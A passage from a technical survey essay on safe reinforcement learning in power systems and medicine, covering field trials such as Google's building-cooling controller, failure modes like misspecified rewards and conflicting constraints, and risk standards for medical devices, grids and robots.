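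In the second trial, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained policies to adjust the strength of electrical pulses from a brain implant for Parkinson's disease (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*). They tested the policies on four patients during monthly clinic visits. The policies controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation did, and the device used less energy. The researchers had estimated each policy's performance from records beforehand, and those estimates ranked the policies well. Off-policy evaluation can therefore work, at least when the records come from the same few patients and the policy controls a single, directly measured quantity.

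The third study, by Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), was a pilot of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. A poor recommendation from this therapy is much less dangerous than a wrong dose of insulin. The three trials show that researchers can test learned policies on people under supervision, but they are too small to estimate how often a policy would break a safety limit in routine care.

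### What energy simulators leave out

Unlike hospital records, an energy simulator can calculate the result of any action, so researchers can count every violation and measure its size, repeat the same fault thousands of times, and compare controllers under identical weather. Su and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of violations, their average and maximum size, and the worst case, along with the usual reward and cost.

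A simulator can test only the constraints that its equations cover. Many grid simulators solve only steady-state equations, so they can show whether a switching order overloads a line, but not whether generators lose synchronism in the seconds after a fault. A controller that violates no constraints in a steady-state simulator can therefore still make the grid unstable.

Real grids can also be much larger than test grids. Su and colleagues note that some models of the Eastern Interconnection, one of the main North American grids, have more than 60,000 nodes. A larger network has more possible actions and more constraints to check, so a method that is fast enough on a small test grid may be too slow on a real one.

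In simulators, the right constraints are also usually specified in advance and the sensors are usually correct. Google's engineers found that neither was true when they tried to control the cooling of real buildings.

### Google's cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at two sites, run with the building-management company Trane. One site was a plant that makes chilled water for several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which equipment to run. The reward was the negative of the energy used.

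The program had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. It handled the two kinds differently. For the action constraints, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all of them, so it could not choose a forbidden one. For the measurements, a group of neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each would reach over the next 15 minutes or so. The program kept a combination of settings only if:

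μ + α·σ ≤ u

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. For example, suppose water must stay below 12 °C. If the networks predict 11.6 °C on average for a combination of settings, with a σ of 0.3, the combination passes with an α of 1 but fails with an α of 2. From the combinations that passed, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar allowance for uncertainty, and occasionally explored another.

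This is a safety filter with a learned model, and it guarantees that measurements stay within their limits only if the model's predictions are right. Luo and colleagues chose it because small violations were acceptable but nobody could say how large a penalty each one deserved. As further protection, a fixed rule decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller may switch on or off only once every two hours and the learned model looked just 15 minutes ahead. The building's own management system also checked each command and could change it.

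The trials ran for three months at each site. Control switched daily between the program and Trane's existing rule-based controller, and the researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. This is much fairer than comparing energy use before and after installing a new controller, because the weather and the number of people in a building change.

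The program saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. The larger saving was in the mixed-use building, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Trane's controller had been tuned before the trials, so the saving over an ordinary controller might be larger. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the program saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, so the saving over a full year could be smaller in a hot climate.

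Luo and colleagues also published results on violations, though only for one site. The program kept measurements within their limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the existing controller's, so it did not save energy simply by letting the building get warmer more often. The rates do not show how far or for how long the measurements exceeded their limits.

The limits changed during the trials. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote contradicted each other, and at times the program had no permitted action left. Others forbade things the old controller did routinely. The engineers relaxed these rules with Trane's help. This was sensible, but it makes the violation rates harder to interpret, because a reading that breaks the original limit may satisfy the relaxed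 one.

Some sensors also drifted, stuck at one value or gave impossible readings, and some used different units from the constraints. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so its records contained little data on new ones. Networks trained on those records learned to make predictions without using the settings, which would have made them useless for predicting whether an action was safe. The engineers improved the networks partly by choosing their inputs by hand and partly by training them only on data from the program's own exploration, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

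### DeepThermal in four coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends settings for coal-fired power stations, such as the positions of the air valves around the furnace. The system was in use at four large plants in China. Raising combustion efficiency by half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

The program learned offline from one to two years of records. Its constraints covered the plant's power output, furnace pressure, and temperatures. Experts gave each type of violation a weight, and a Lagrange multiplier enforced a limit on the expected total of the weighted violations during training. Because a single limit covers them all, a policy can offset a larger pressure violation with a smaller temperature violation. The program also rejected simulated data when its model of the furnace seemed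 unreliable, and reduced the reward for situations that the records rarely covered.

Only the human operators checked individual recommendations while the plant was running. They saw the current and recommended settings side by side and made the changes themselves, and they would presumably have refused an obviously dangerous recommendation.

In three tests at a plant in Nanning, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points within about an hour. Three tests in Langfang had maximum gains of 0.51 to 0.65 points. These figures are weaker evidence than Google's because most of the tests lasted only 60 to 90 minutes and compared each plant with its own starting point, without a control period. The figures are also the largest gains during each test, and the highest point of a fluctuating measurement is usually above its starting point even if nothing has improved.

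Zhan and colleagues write that the system operated safely at all four plants and passed acceptance checks by industry experts. They do not report how often power output, pressure or temperature left the permitted range, or how often operators rejected a recommendation. Their numerical test of the constraint method used a simulated running robot with a limit on the force in its joints. The method kept the robot within three different limits, which shows that the algorithm can work but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a furnace.

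### Other field demonstrations

Heating and cooling systems have the longest field record. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Field Demonstrations of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 24 papers on homes and 80 on commercial buildings. They judged that 71 per cent of the demonstrations estimated performance with methods that could be unreliable. The rest cut costs by an average of 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings, weighted by the length of each experiment. Google's savings are close to those found in these other careful trials.

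These averages combine reinforcement learning with MPC, so they do not show what learning adds. In the simulated house in Brussels, MPC did better than reinforcement learning. The headline results are also about money, which a controller can save by letting rooms get slightly too warm or cold, so a saving means little without a matching figure for comfort.

Su and colleagues list several commercial systems that they count as reinforcement learning. One adjusts four gas turbines in Dubai to reduce emissions. Another cut electricity use by almost 12 per cent in pilot tests at small Canadian data centres. A third cut spending on heating and cooling by 54 per cent in a northern European building that already used little energy, reportedly without reducing comfort. Su and colleagues give no constraint violation rates for any of these systems. The 54 per cent figure is far above the average in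 Khabbazi and colleagues' review and would need a controlled trial to be convincing.

It is not always clear whether a system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts Google's trials in commercial buildings but not its earlier work in data centres, because it found no public primary source showing that the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, write that the two systems use similar algorithms. The difference between reinforcement learning and predictive control is small for a program that predicts the effects of thousands of actions and picks the best.

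### Does deployment show that a system is safe?

Su and colleagues list deployments of ordinary and safe reinforcement learning together. They argue that any method in practical use "must inherently adhere to safe RL principles and avoid constraint violations". If this were true, every successful deployment would be evidence for safe reinforcement learning.

Safe reinforcement learning does not always keep real systems within their limits. Google's program sometimes exceeded its limits on measurements, as did the conventional controller it replaced. The four houses in Ruddick and colleagues' 48-day test exceeded their grid limit despite a safety filter. No one can check from the published results whether the coal plants and the commercial systems stayed within their limits.

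The weaker claim that no operator would install a learned controller without some protection against serious harm is more plausible. But much of that protection may come from outside the learning method. In Google's trials, the building's management system checked the commands, and in the coal plants people carried them out. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a common arrangement in which a supervisory program only suggests set points and the building's existing control loops apply them. A policy trained without constraints could run for years in such a system without an accident, and its record would be evidence that the safeguards work.

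García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning is broad enough to include most of these systems. Under that definition, the premise is nearly true but almost uninformative. If every deployed system counts as safe, no failure in the field could be evidence against the methods. A better test is whether the published results include the constraints, how the system enforced them, how many violations occurred and how large they were, and how often another safeguard had to intervene. Among the large deployments, Google's trials come closest to meeting this test.

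### Grid tasks for which the methods are unsuitable

Almost all these deployments are in buildings or individual plants. Su and colleagues identify four situations in which they consider safe reinforcement learning currently unsuitable for power systems.

| Task or situation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Relay protection and emergency control | Equipment must isolate a fault within milliseconds, wherever and however it occurs. Training cannot cover every fault, and the response may come too late. |
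| Core grid dispatch with strict safety requirements | The policy may occasionally break a constraint. Conventional optimization and MPC give firmer assurances. |
| Systems with well-known parameters and accurate models | Conventional methods are usually more efficient and reliable, so learning adds little. |
| Situations with scarce or unreliable data | Records of extreme weather and other rare events do not cover all the conditions that the controller might face. |

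The first two reasons are convincing, but the boundary around dispatch is unclear. Su and colleagues also list controlling conventional generators as a suitable use, because a trained network can replace a slow optimization. Setting generator output is a large part of dispatch, so the distinction must depend on how serious an error would be and whether another system checks the result. They also consider restoring the grid after a failure suitable, but large blackouts are rare and leave few records, so a policy for that task would have to learn almost entirely in a simulator.

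The filters that can enforce a hard limit on the state of a grid need an accurate model, but conventional control also works well with an accurate model. This is a general difficulty for safe reinforcement learning, which is left with speed as its main advantage. Solving the full equations for a large grid can take too long, while a trained neural network produces an action almost at once. That advantage disappears if the filter has to solve the same equations to check the action, so these methods are most useful where checking an action is much easier than finding a good one.

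## Failures that surveys report

Surveys of both fields describe failures that a better learning algorithm does not fix. These failures come from how people specified the problem, from changes in the patient or the plant, or from the people who use the system. For example, an accurate filter can enforce the wrong limit, and a fast policy can optimise for the wrong goal. Most of the evidence is survey authors' judgement, although experiments have measured a few of these failures directly.

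### Rewards that stand in badly for the goal

Zhao warns that rewarding shorter hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. The reward is tempting because hospitals want shorter stays and length of stay is easy to record. Suppose a program loses one point for each day a patient stays and ten points if the patient has to return. Sending the patient home two days early saves two points. If this raises the risk of readmission from 10 to 25 per cent, the expected penalty rises by only 1.5 points, so early discharge scores higher. A heavier penalty would fix this example, but no penalty can account for patients who die at home or return to a different hospital if the first hospital's records show neither.

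Liu, See and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, including one of a program that decided when to take patients off the ventilator. The program's reward fell with every extra hour of ventilation, but rose if the patient's vital signs and laboratory results were steady and normal afterwards. Rewarding steady, normal results matters because stopping ventilation too early or too late is associated with higher mortality.

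Using survival as the reward also has drawbacks. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of healthcare reinforcement learning, reports that 90-day mortality gives sparse, late feedback and depends partly on things outside medical care, such as a patient's social and economic circumstances. It can also be the wrong measure for the decision. In their review, Liu, See and colleagues describe a study that chose hourly glucose targets for septic patients but rewarded only survival at 90 days. They suggest that glucose stability or complications would have been more relevant.

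Researchers use simulated insulin treatment to study this kind of failure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a test in which the true goal is to keep a standard measure of health risk low, but the reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses simulated benchmarks in which training on a poorly chosen reward led to policies that did badly on the true goal.

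One proposed method repairs a flawed reward instead of replacing it. A person compares pairs of runs, one from the trained policy and one from an existing reference policy. If the person prefers the run with the lower reward, a neural network learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for what happened in the other run. The method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula generated the preferences in the experiments, so the results do not show how well doctors would make these comparisons. A doctor can easily see which of two glucose charts is better, but may not know which of two sepsis treatments was better. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinical narratives to make that judgment, though these can leave out the same things as other records.

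Another remedy is to train against the worst reward that could plausibly be the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the written reward has a known correlation ρ with the true reward under a reference policy. They prove that a new policy's improvement in true reward is at least:

ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − m²)

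Here m is how far the policy raises the average written reward, and D measures how differently it behaves from the reference policy. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. If m is 1 and D is 2, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.46 when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 0.5, it gives −0.37, so the true reward could fall. The guarantee covers only situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. It also requires a value for ρ, which nobody can measure directly because the true reward is unknown.

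A simpler check is to change the reward slightly and train again. Zhao argues that if small changes produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the specification rather than a successful policy. Many of Roggeveen and colleagues' ventilation policies failed this test. However, the test cannot detect a harm that every version of the reward leaves out.

Designers can also add safety limits that override an imperfect reward. *SAFE_DTx* does this for software that treats depression. The reward is the patient's engagement with the therapy, and expert-written rules remove unsafe options before the program compares the rest. If a prediction is too uncertain, the program falls back on a low-risk protocol. In a simulation of 100 patients over 56 days, it never broke the safety limits, while an unconstrained program caused adverse events in more than half the runs. This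 is weak evidence that the limits made the difference, because the unconstrained program also pursued a different goal.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

The sepsis policy that Fang and colleagues examined had no limit on vasopressor doses and gave very high doses more often than doctors did. It exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.44 per cent of decisions and 0.9 micrograms in 7.40 per cent, so nearly every dose above the lower threshold was also above the higher one.

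Their figure for abrupt changes is less reliable. They report that the policy changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms in 21 per cent of cases. Such a change requires a dose above 0.75 micrograms before or after it, so if only 7.44 per cent of doses are that high, at most about 15 per cent of changes can be that large. Either the two percentages have different denominators or one of them is wrong.

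A dose cap would remove the highest doses, but Fang and colleagues object that a simple cap ignores differences in what patients can tolerate. They instead inferred limits from doctors' decisions, which avoided the high doses, though perhaps by undertreating the sickest patients.

People often recognise a dangerous action more easily than they can write a rule against it, as the facility managers in Google's cooling trials found. Yu and colleagues describe a method in which a person watches the program train and stops unacceptable actions, while a second program, called a blocker, learns to imitate those interventions. The method needs no model of the system, but the blocker can prevent only fairly simple accidents. In complex environments, the person may have to supervise for more than a year.

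Grid limits can also depend on the operating mode. A microgrid connected to the main network can import power when a cloud covers its solar panels, but an isolated one needs its own reserve. Bui and colleagues therefore recommend limits that adapt to the mode. Such limits work only if the designer has anticipated each mode and the controller correctly detects the current one.

### Limits that no action can satisfy

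Safety rules can conflict so that no action satisfies all of them. Suppose a septic patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mm Hg, the largest permitted doses of fluid and vasopressor would raise it only to 60, and another rule requires at least 65. An action filter then has no solution, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising in training until it reaches its maximum. In Google's trials, contradictory rules sometimes left the program with no permitted action until the engineers relaxed the rules.

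Su and colleagues suggest ranking the constraints and satisfying the critical ones first. One way is to let the less important limit give way by an amount s and make s as small as possible:

minimise s subject to h₁(a) ≤ 0, h₂(a) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

Here h₁ is positive when action a breaks the more important limit, and h₂ is positive when it breaks the other. If the dose ceilings come first, the patient receives the maximum doses and s is 5 mm Hg. If blood pressure comes first, the program exceeds the ceilings. The formula cannot determine which order is safer, which may differ between a patient with heart disease and one with a brain injury.

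If a microgrid with 80 kW of generation and 100 kW of demand loses its connection to the main grid, the controller can disconnect 20 kW of demand to keep the rest running. This is an established last resort, called load shedding, and Bui and colleagues review several programs that learn how to do it in emergencies. Doctors have no equivalent option when treating a patient. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some patients cannot recover under any treatment. If a program keeps raising these patients' doses to meet a limit that cannot be met, it may only add to the harm.

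### Unrecorded conditions and reasons

Hidden differences between patients can mislead both the program and the people who set its limits. Fang and colleagues cite research linking vasopressor doses above 1 microgram per kilogram per minute to a mortality rate of 90 per cent. Doctors give such doses mainly to patients who are already close to death, so the high mortality rate is not by itself a strong reason to forbid them.

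Suppose 800 patients are moderately ill and 200 are severely ill, but the records don't show which. A high dose raises survival from 80 to 90 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 30 per cent in the second. Doctors give it to 80 of the moderately ill patients and 180 of the severely ill. In the records, 48 per cent of patients on the high dose survive, compared with 78 per cent of the others. These figures would seem to strongly support a rule against the high dose, but more patients would die under that rule.

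Alif and colleagues left diabetes out of their simulated sepsis records and found that even one missing condition can matter a great deal. Gaps in the records can also be informative, since a missing laboratory test may mean that the doctor was not worried. Zhao notes that filling such gaps with estimated values can erase this information.

Many studies use the same data, which makes agreement between them less reassuring. Of the 21 intensive-care studies that Liu, See and colleagues reviewed, 15 used versions of the MIMIC database. If that database omits doctors' reasons for a treatment, all 15 studies may share the same error.

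Energy systems also have hidden conditions. Su and colleagues report gaps in grid measurements and inaccurate parameters, especially in distribution networks. Engineers can often install another sensor to measure what is missing, but healthcare researchers using past records cannot recover what a doctor noticed but did not record.

When doctors' reasons are missing from the records, Zhao recommends testing how the result changes under different assumptions. In the example, researchers could calculate how much sicker the high-dose patients would have to be for the drug to help. This would show how fragile the conclusion is, but not how sick the patients were.

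### Patients and equipment that change

Suppose two identical power lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share a flow of 160 megawatts, so each carries 80. If one disconnects, the other has to carry all 160, which exceeds its limit. A policy trained only with both lines in service may still treat a flow of 160 megawatts as safe.

Smaller changes can also cause violations. Su and colleagues warn that, unless they allow for uncertainty, many safe learning methods settle close to their limits, where the reward is highest. Ageing can then use up the remaining margin. In the earlier example of a three-hour outage, a house needed 3 kWh in reserve, or 30 per cent of a 10 kWh battery. If the battery's capacity falls to 8 kWh and the filter still holds 30 per cent, the reserve lasts only 2.4 hours.

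Medical practice changes as well. The MIMIC-III records cover 2001 to 2012, but Zhang and Mi filtered sepsis treatment using guidelines from 2021, nine years after the latest records. A policy could improve on the care in those records and still be worse than current care. If researchers randomly split patients into training and test groups, both groups reflect the same old practice. Zhao recommends testing on later years and other hospitals instead. He adds that a new policy can bring patients into states that were rare in the records, where its model may be unreliable.

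For grids, Su and colleagues suggest using neural networks that take the grid's layout as an input, training them on many layouts, and letting them continue to learn during operation. But a grid with 1,000 lines has nearly 500,000 possible pairs of simultaneous outages, so training can cover only some of them. Learning during operation can also bring trial and error back to the live system.

For hospitals, Zhao recommends monitoring the program's actions, patients' outcomes and clinicians' overrides, and withdrawing or retesting the program if these change substantially. This limits the damage, but some patients may receive outdated treatment before anyone notices.

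There is little direct evidence of how much a given mismatch reduces safety. Su and colleagues write that nobody has comprehensively studied this for power systems. In medicine, the closest measurement is the drop in time in range when Kwon and colleagues moved their insulin policies to new simulated patients. That experiment tested differences between patients, not changes over time.

### Commands that arrive late or fail

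Emergency grid control may have to act within 100 to 300 milliseconds, including the time to measure the problem, send the data, compute a response and operate the equipment. If the frequency is falling by 1 Hz per second and these steps take 300 milliseconds, it will have fallen another 0.3 Hz by the time the command takes effect, so a correction based on the original reading will be too small.

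Su and colleagues suggest having the controller either forecast the system's state and store commands near the equipment in advance, or adjust each command for the expected delay. Neither remedy works well in every emergency. Forecasts usually miss sudden faults, and an adjustment for a 300-millisecond delay is wrong if congestion on the communications network doubles the delay.

A command can also get lost, or a worn valve may not move as far as it should. Su and colleagues recommend comparing the expected and measured results, switching to backup equipment if they differ, and resending any command that the equipment does not acknowledge. Resending takes time, and the equipment may carry out the same command twice. If a generator receives an instruction to add 5 kW but its acknowledgement gets lost, a second instruction would add another 5 kW. A command that specifies the total output avoids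 this.

A safety filter's failure can be more serious, depending on how the policy was trained. Yu and colleagues explain that if a filter replaces unsafe actions without reducing the reward, the policy does not learn to avoid them and will always need the filter. If the filter then fails, those unsafe actions reach the equipment. Penalizing the policy for each correction reduces this dependence but does not guarantee that the policy is safe without the filter.

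Hospital records can misrepresent when treatment happened. Zhao points out that a recorded action may be the order for a treatment rather than its delivery. If a doctor orders a drug at 10.00 and a nurse gives it at noon, the program may wrongly learn that the drug has no effect for two hours. Distorted timing also made policies worse in Frost and colleagues' insulin simulations.

### More devices and more limits

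Engineers usually want a grid to keep working after the loss of any one line. In a grid with 1,000 lines, they have to check the other 999 after each possible loss, which gives nearly a million limits. Even with only 1,000 independent limits, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10 per cent.

Dividing control of the grid among several programs makes each task smaller, but the programs can together cause problems that none causes alone. Suppose ten houses share a transformer with a capacity of 40 kW, and each house may draw up to 5 kW. If every house draws its full 5 kW, the total is 50 kW, which overloads the transformer. Su and colleagues warn that programs with only local information may be unable to find actions that keep the whole grid stable. Bui and colleagues suggest a central controller that enforces limits across all the programs,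 but this brings back some of the communication and computation that dividing control was supposed to avoid.

In healthcare, this problem arises mainly when a program allocates shared resources. Zhao notes that giving one patient an appointment or a monitor can delay care for another, so a policy's value must include waiting times as well as the benefit to the patients it selects.

### Harm that averages hide

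Suppose a new policy raises survival from 80 to 84 per cent among 900 patients but lowers it from 70 to 50 per cent among another 100. Overall survival rises from 79 to 80.6 per cent, so the policy looks like an improvement. One of the *MedGym* policies for simulated sepsis patients showed a similar pattern.

A separate limit for each group would reveal this harm if the groups were large enough. With 100 patients and a survival rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 20 patients it is about 22, so a real difference can easily go undetected. Zhao therefore warns against treating similar but uncertain results as proof that a policy affects two groups equally.

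Unequal treatment can also reinforce itself: if a program gives a group less care, the group benefits less, and the new records then seem to justify giving it even less. Zhao cites widely used medical risk scores that encoded racial disparities because they relied on costs. When one group receives less care for the same illness, its costs are lower, so the score can make the group look healthier than it is.

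*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most constrained methods limit expected costs and that work on fairness often compares only group averages. It proposes making the whole range of outcomes comparable for patients who start out similar. This could reveal a small group with very bad results, but someone must still decide which patients count as similar, and comparable outcomes can be equally poor.

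The same arithmetic applies to a power network. If 99 of 100 points stay within the voltage range and one exceeds it by 0.05, the average excess is 0.0005. Customers at that point still experience the full excess, perhaps every day if they live at the end of a long line. Reporting the worst point as well as the average would show how large their excess is.

### Advice that people trust too much or ignore

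*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many. Zhao warns that both can cause harm even when the program is accurate on its own.

Suppose a warning system checks 1,000 treatment decisions, ten of which are dangerous. It flags nine of the ten, but also 5 per cent of the safe ones, or about 50. Roughly five in six warnings are false, and clinicians who get used to dismissing warnings may dismiss some of the nine real ones too. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false warnings but miss more dangers. If the warnings became almost perfect, clinicians might stop checking the decisions that the system did not flag.

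Legal responsibility can make it harder for doctors to exercise good judgement. Liu, See and colleagues point out that it is unclear who is to blame when a doctor follows the program's advice and the patient does badly. A doctor who rejects the advice may also face blame for a poor outcome.

In power systems, Su and colleagues worry mainly that operators will trust a neural network too little because they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. They recommend clearer displays, explanations, simulator training, and starting with low-risk tasks. These measures may persuade operators to use a system, but greater trust helps only if the recommendations are reliable. Zhao cautions that an explanation can sound plausible without showing the real cause of a recommendation. He recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how quickly people respond, and when they override it.

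| Failure | Field | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stands in badly for the goal | Both, with clearer cases in medicine | Measured on simulated benchmarks; judgement for length of stay |
| Missing limit | Both | Measured on sepsis records; observed in Google's cooling trials |
| Limits that no action can satisfy | Mainly energy | Observed in Google's trials, without a published count |
| Unrecorded conditions and reasons | Mainly medicine | Measured in a sepsis simulator; judgement for real hospitals |
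| Changed equipment, grid layout or clinical practice | Both | Judgement; a related loss measured on new simulated patients |
| Late or failed execution | Mainly energy | Judgement for grids; a related timing effect measured in simulated insulin treatment |
| Growth in devices and limits | Mainly energy | Judgement |
| Harm hidden by averages | Mainly medicine | Measured in simulated sepsis patients; judgement for real patients |
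| Too much or too little trust | Both, with over-trust mainly in medicine | Judgement |

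## Acceptable risk in medicine, power systems and robotics

No controller can rule out every failure, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That judgement depends on how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, who suffers it, and who benefits from the risk. Most patients would accept an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death if they had a 30 per cent risk of dying from their disease without it. Hardly anyone would accept the same risk to remove a harmless mole, and nobody should have to accept it to save someone else money.

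A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) represents only part of this judgement. The constraint cost represents severity, the expectation accounts for probability, and the reward represents the gain. The formula does not distinguish permanent harm from temporary harm, or one victim from another, unless the designer gives each its own cost. The designer therefore makes much of the judgement when choosing the bound d, which no algorithm can determine.

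Researchers disagree on what "safe" means. Gu and colleagues list several definitions. One defines safety as controlling known dangers "to attain an acceptable level of risk". Another requires that the agent never reach an unsafe state. A third requires that the agent can always return to any state it has visited, which allows reversible errors. A patient whose glucose dips to 65 mg/dL for ten minutes and recovers has been in an unsafe state, but the error was reversible and most doctors would accept the risk.

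### How researchers describe risk

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. They proposed one that covers both bad luck, where an action that could have turned out well turns out badly, and ignorance, where an action the agent has not tried enough leads somewhere undesirable. By this definition, a hole in the floor is not a risk if the agent knows where it is and never slips.

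They then counted 178 dangers in the 72 papers. Of these, 148 mainly threatened the agent, such as a robot that might crash, and 67 had no real-world consequences because the experiment was a game or an abstract puzzle. Only two came from medicine, and both concerned variation in the reward. None of the papers used a worst-case criterion, although Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest it when lives are at stake.

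The medical figure is partly an effect of the search, which covered computer science, engineering and closely related fields and accepted only papers from AI venues, so much of the work on sepsis would not have qualified. Another finding is harder to attribute to the search. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no danger with an estimated probability below 1 per cent at the moments when it could occur, although they could not estimate a probability for 35 of the dangers, and a few of those may be rare. The pattern still makes sense, because an algorithm that learns from experience can learn about a hazard it meets every few steps but not about one it would meet once in a million steps.

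Their own scheme also has gaps. It doesn't record who gains, and its severity scale rates both the destruction of a robot and the death of a person as "fatal" because it measures how badly the target is affected, whatever the target is. The scheme treats a mishap as reversible if the agent can still reach its goal without losing reward. A delivery robot that broke a bystander's arm but arrived on time could therefore have had a reversible mishap, unless the designer had included the injury in the reward.

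Still, they recommend good questions for designers to ask, such as which situations the agent should avoid at all costs and whether avoiding them matters more than reaching the goal. The people who write safety rules for hospitals, grids and factories have had to answer such questions for decades.

### Medical rules

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers must write down their own criteria for acceptable risk, since the standard does not set a level. They must then reduce each risk through safer design if possible, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. If a risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is impracticable, it can still be accepted if the manufacturer shows that the device's medical benefit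 outweighs it.

US rules for automated insulin dosing are more specific about the sensor than about the program that sets the dose. For a glucose monitor that feeds a dosing program, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trial data showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 85 per cent of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the true value and more than 98 per cent are within 40 mg/dL. During the trial, the monitor must also never show more than 180 mg/dL when the patient's blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Such an error could make a pump give insulin to someone who already has too much.

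This last rule is a hard constraint only on the comparisons in the trial. Even if none of 10,000 comparisons shows the dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. The FDA sets no numerical limit on low glucose for the dosing program itself. It requires clinical data that it considers appropriate, which leaves the judgement to its reviewers.

An international consensus that Battelino and colleagues published in 2019 recommends that most people with diabetes spend less than 4 per cent of the time (just under an hour a day) with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, and less than 1 per cent (about 15 minutes) below 54 mg/dL. For older people and others at high risk, the limit for time below 70 mg/dL is 1 per cent. These treatment goals have no legal force, but they are the nearest thing medicine has to an agreed constraint cost for insulin.

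Like other limits on averages, the targets allow harm to be concentrated in a single episode. Doctors usually assess them over two weeks, and 1 per cent of two weeks is about three hours and 20 minutes. A patient could spend all of that time below 54 in one night and still meet the target. The consensus also sets no threshold below 54, so a reading of 20 counts the same as one of 53.

### Power-system rules

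Like the glucose targets, the European voltage standard EN 50160, whose limits appeared earlier, restricts how long values may be low. It also sets a minimum for every ten-minute average, which the glucose targets do not. However, the voltage limits apply only under normal operating conditions, so a storm or a major fault can suspend them.

The *N-1 rule* protects the network as a whole by requiring everything still in service to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or generator. The two lines in the earlier example, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, broke this rule when they shared a flow of 160 megawatts, even though neither was overloaded. To comply, the operator would have to keep the total flow at or below 100 megawatts, leaving at least half of the lines' combined capacity unused.

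In its basic form, the rule ignores probability, so it treats a line that fails every month the same as one that has never failed. This makes the rule easy to check and hard to dispute, but somewhat wasteful. The rule also assumes that operators recover between failures. Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines, and each fails once a year and takes ten hours to repair. On average, slightly more than one other line will fail during each repair, so the operator has to rearrange the flows after every failure to make the grid secure again. For the limits that protect a whole North American interconnection, operators have at most 30 minutes to correct a violation.

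Planners use a different kind of rule to decide how many power stations to build. In much of North America, the expected number of days with a shortage must not exceed one in ten years. This rule counts a ten-minute shortage in one town the same as a shortage that leaves millions of people without power all day. In February 2021, Texas cut off power to customers for several days in a row during extreme cold, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. In 2024, the state's regulator adopted a standard that keeps the one-in-ten target but also limits how long a shortage may last and how much demand it may affect.

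Great Britain's target of about three hours of expected electricity shortage a year comes from an explicit trade-off. The government estimated in 2013 that an extra kilowatt of generating capacity cost about £47 a year and that customers valued a kilowatt-hour of lost supply at about £17. On these figures, extra capacity is worth building if there would otherwise be a shortage for more than 47/17, or about 2.8, hours a year. The calculation uses the same value of lost supply for every customer, although an hour without power is much worse for someone on a ventilator at home.

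### Robot rules

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, traditionally relied on keeping people away from them. A fence encloses the robot, and opening the gate stops it. Where people and robots share a space, the robot may instead slow down or stop as someone approaches. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres during a half-second stop, so the robot has to begin stopping while the person is at least that far away, and further if it is moving towards them.

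Other robots may touch people, within limits on force and pressure that vary by body part. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set these limits, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated them. A robot may press on a person's chest with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, or 280 newtons in a brief impact. The specification gives no allowance for brief impacts to the face or skull. The pressure limits come from experiments that measured when volunteers began to feel pain, so they are well below the level that would cause a serious injury.

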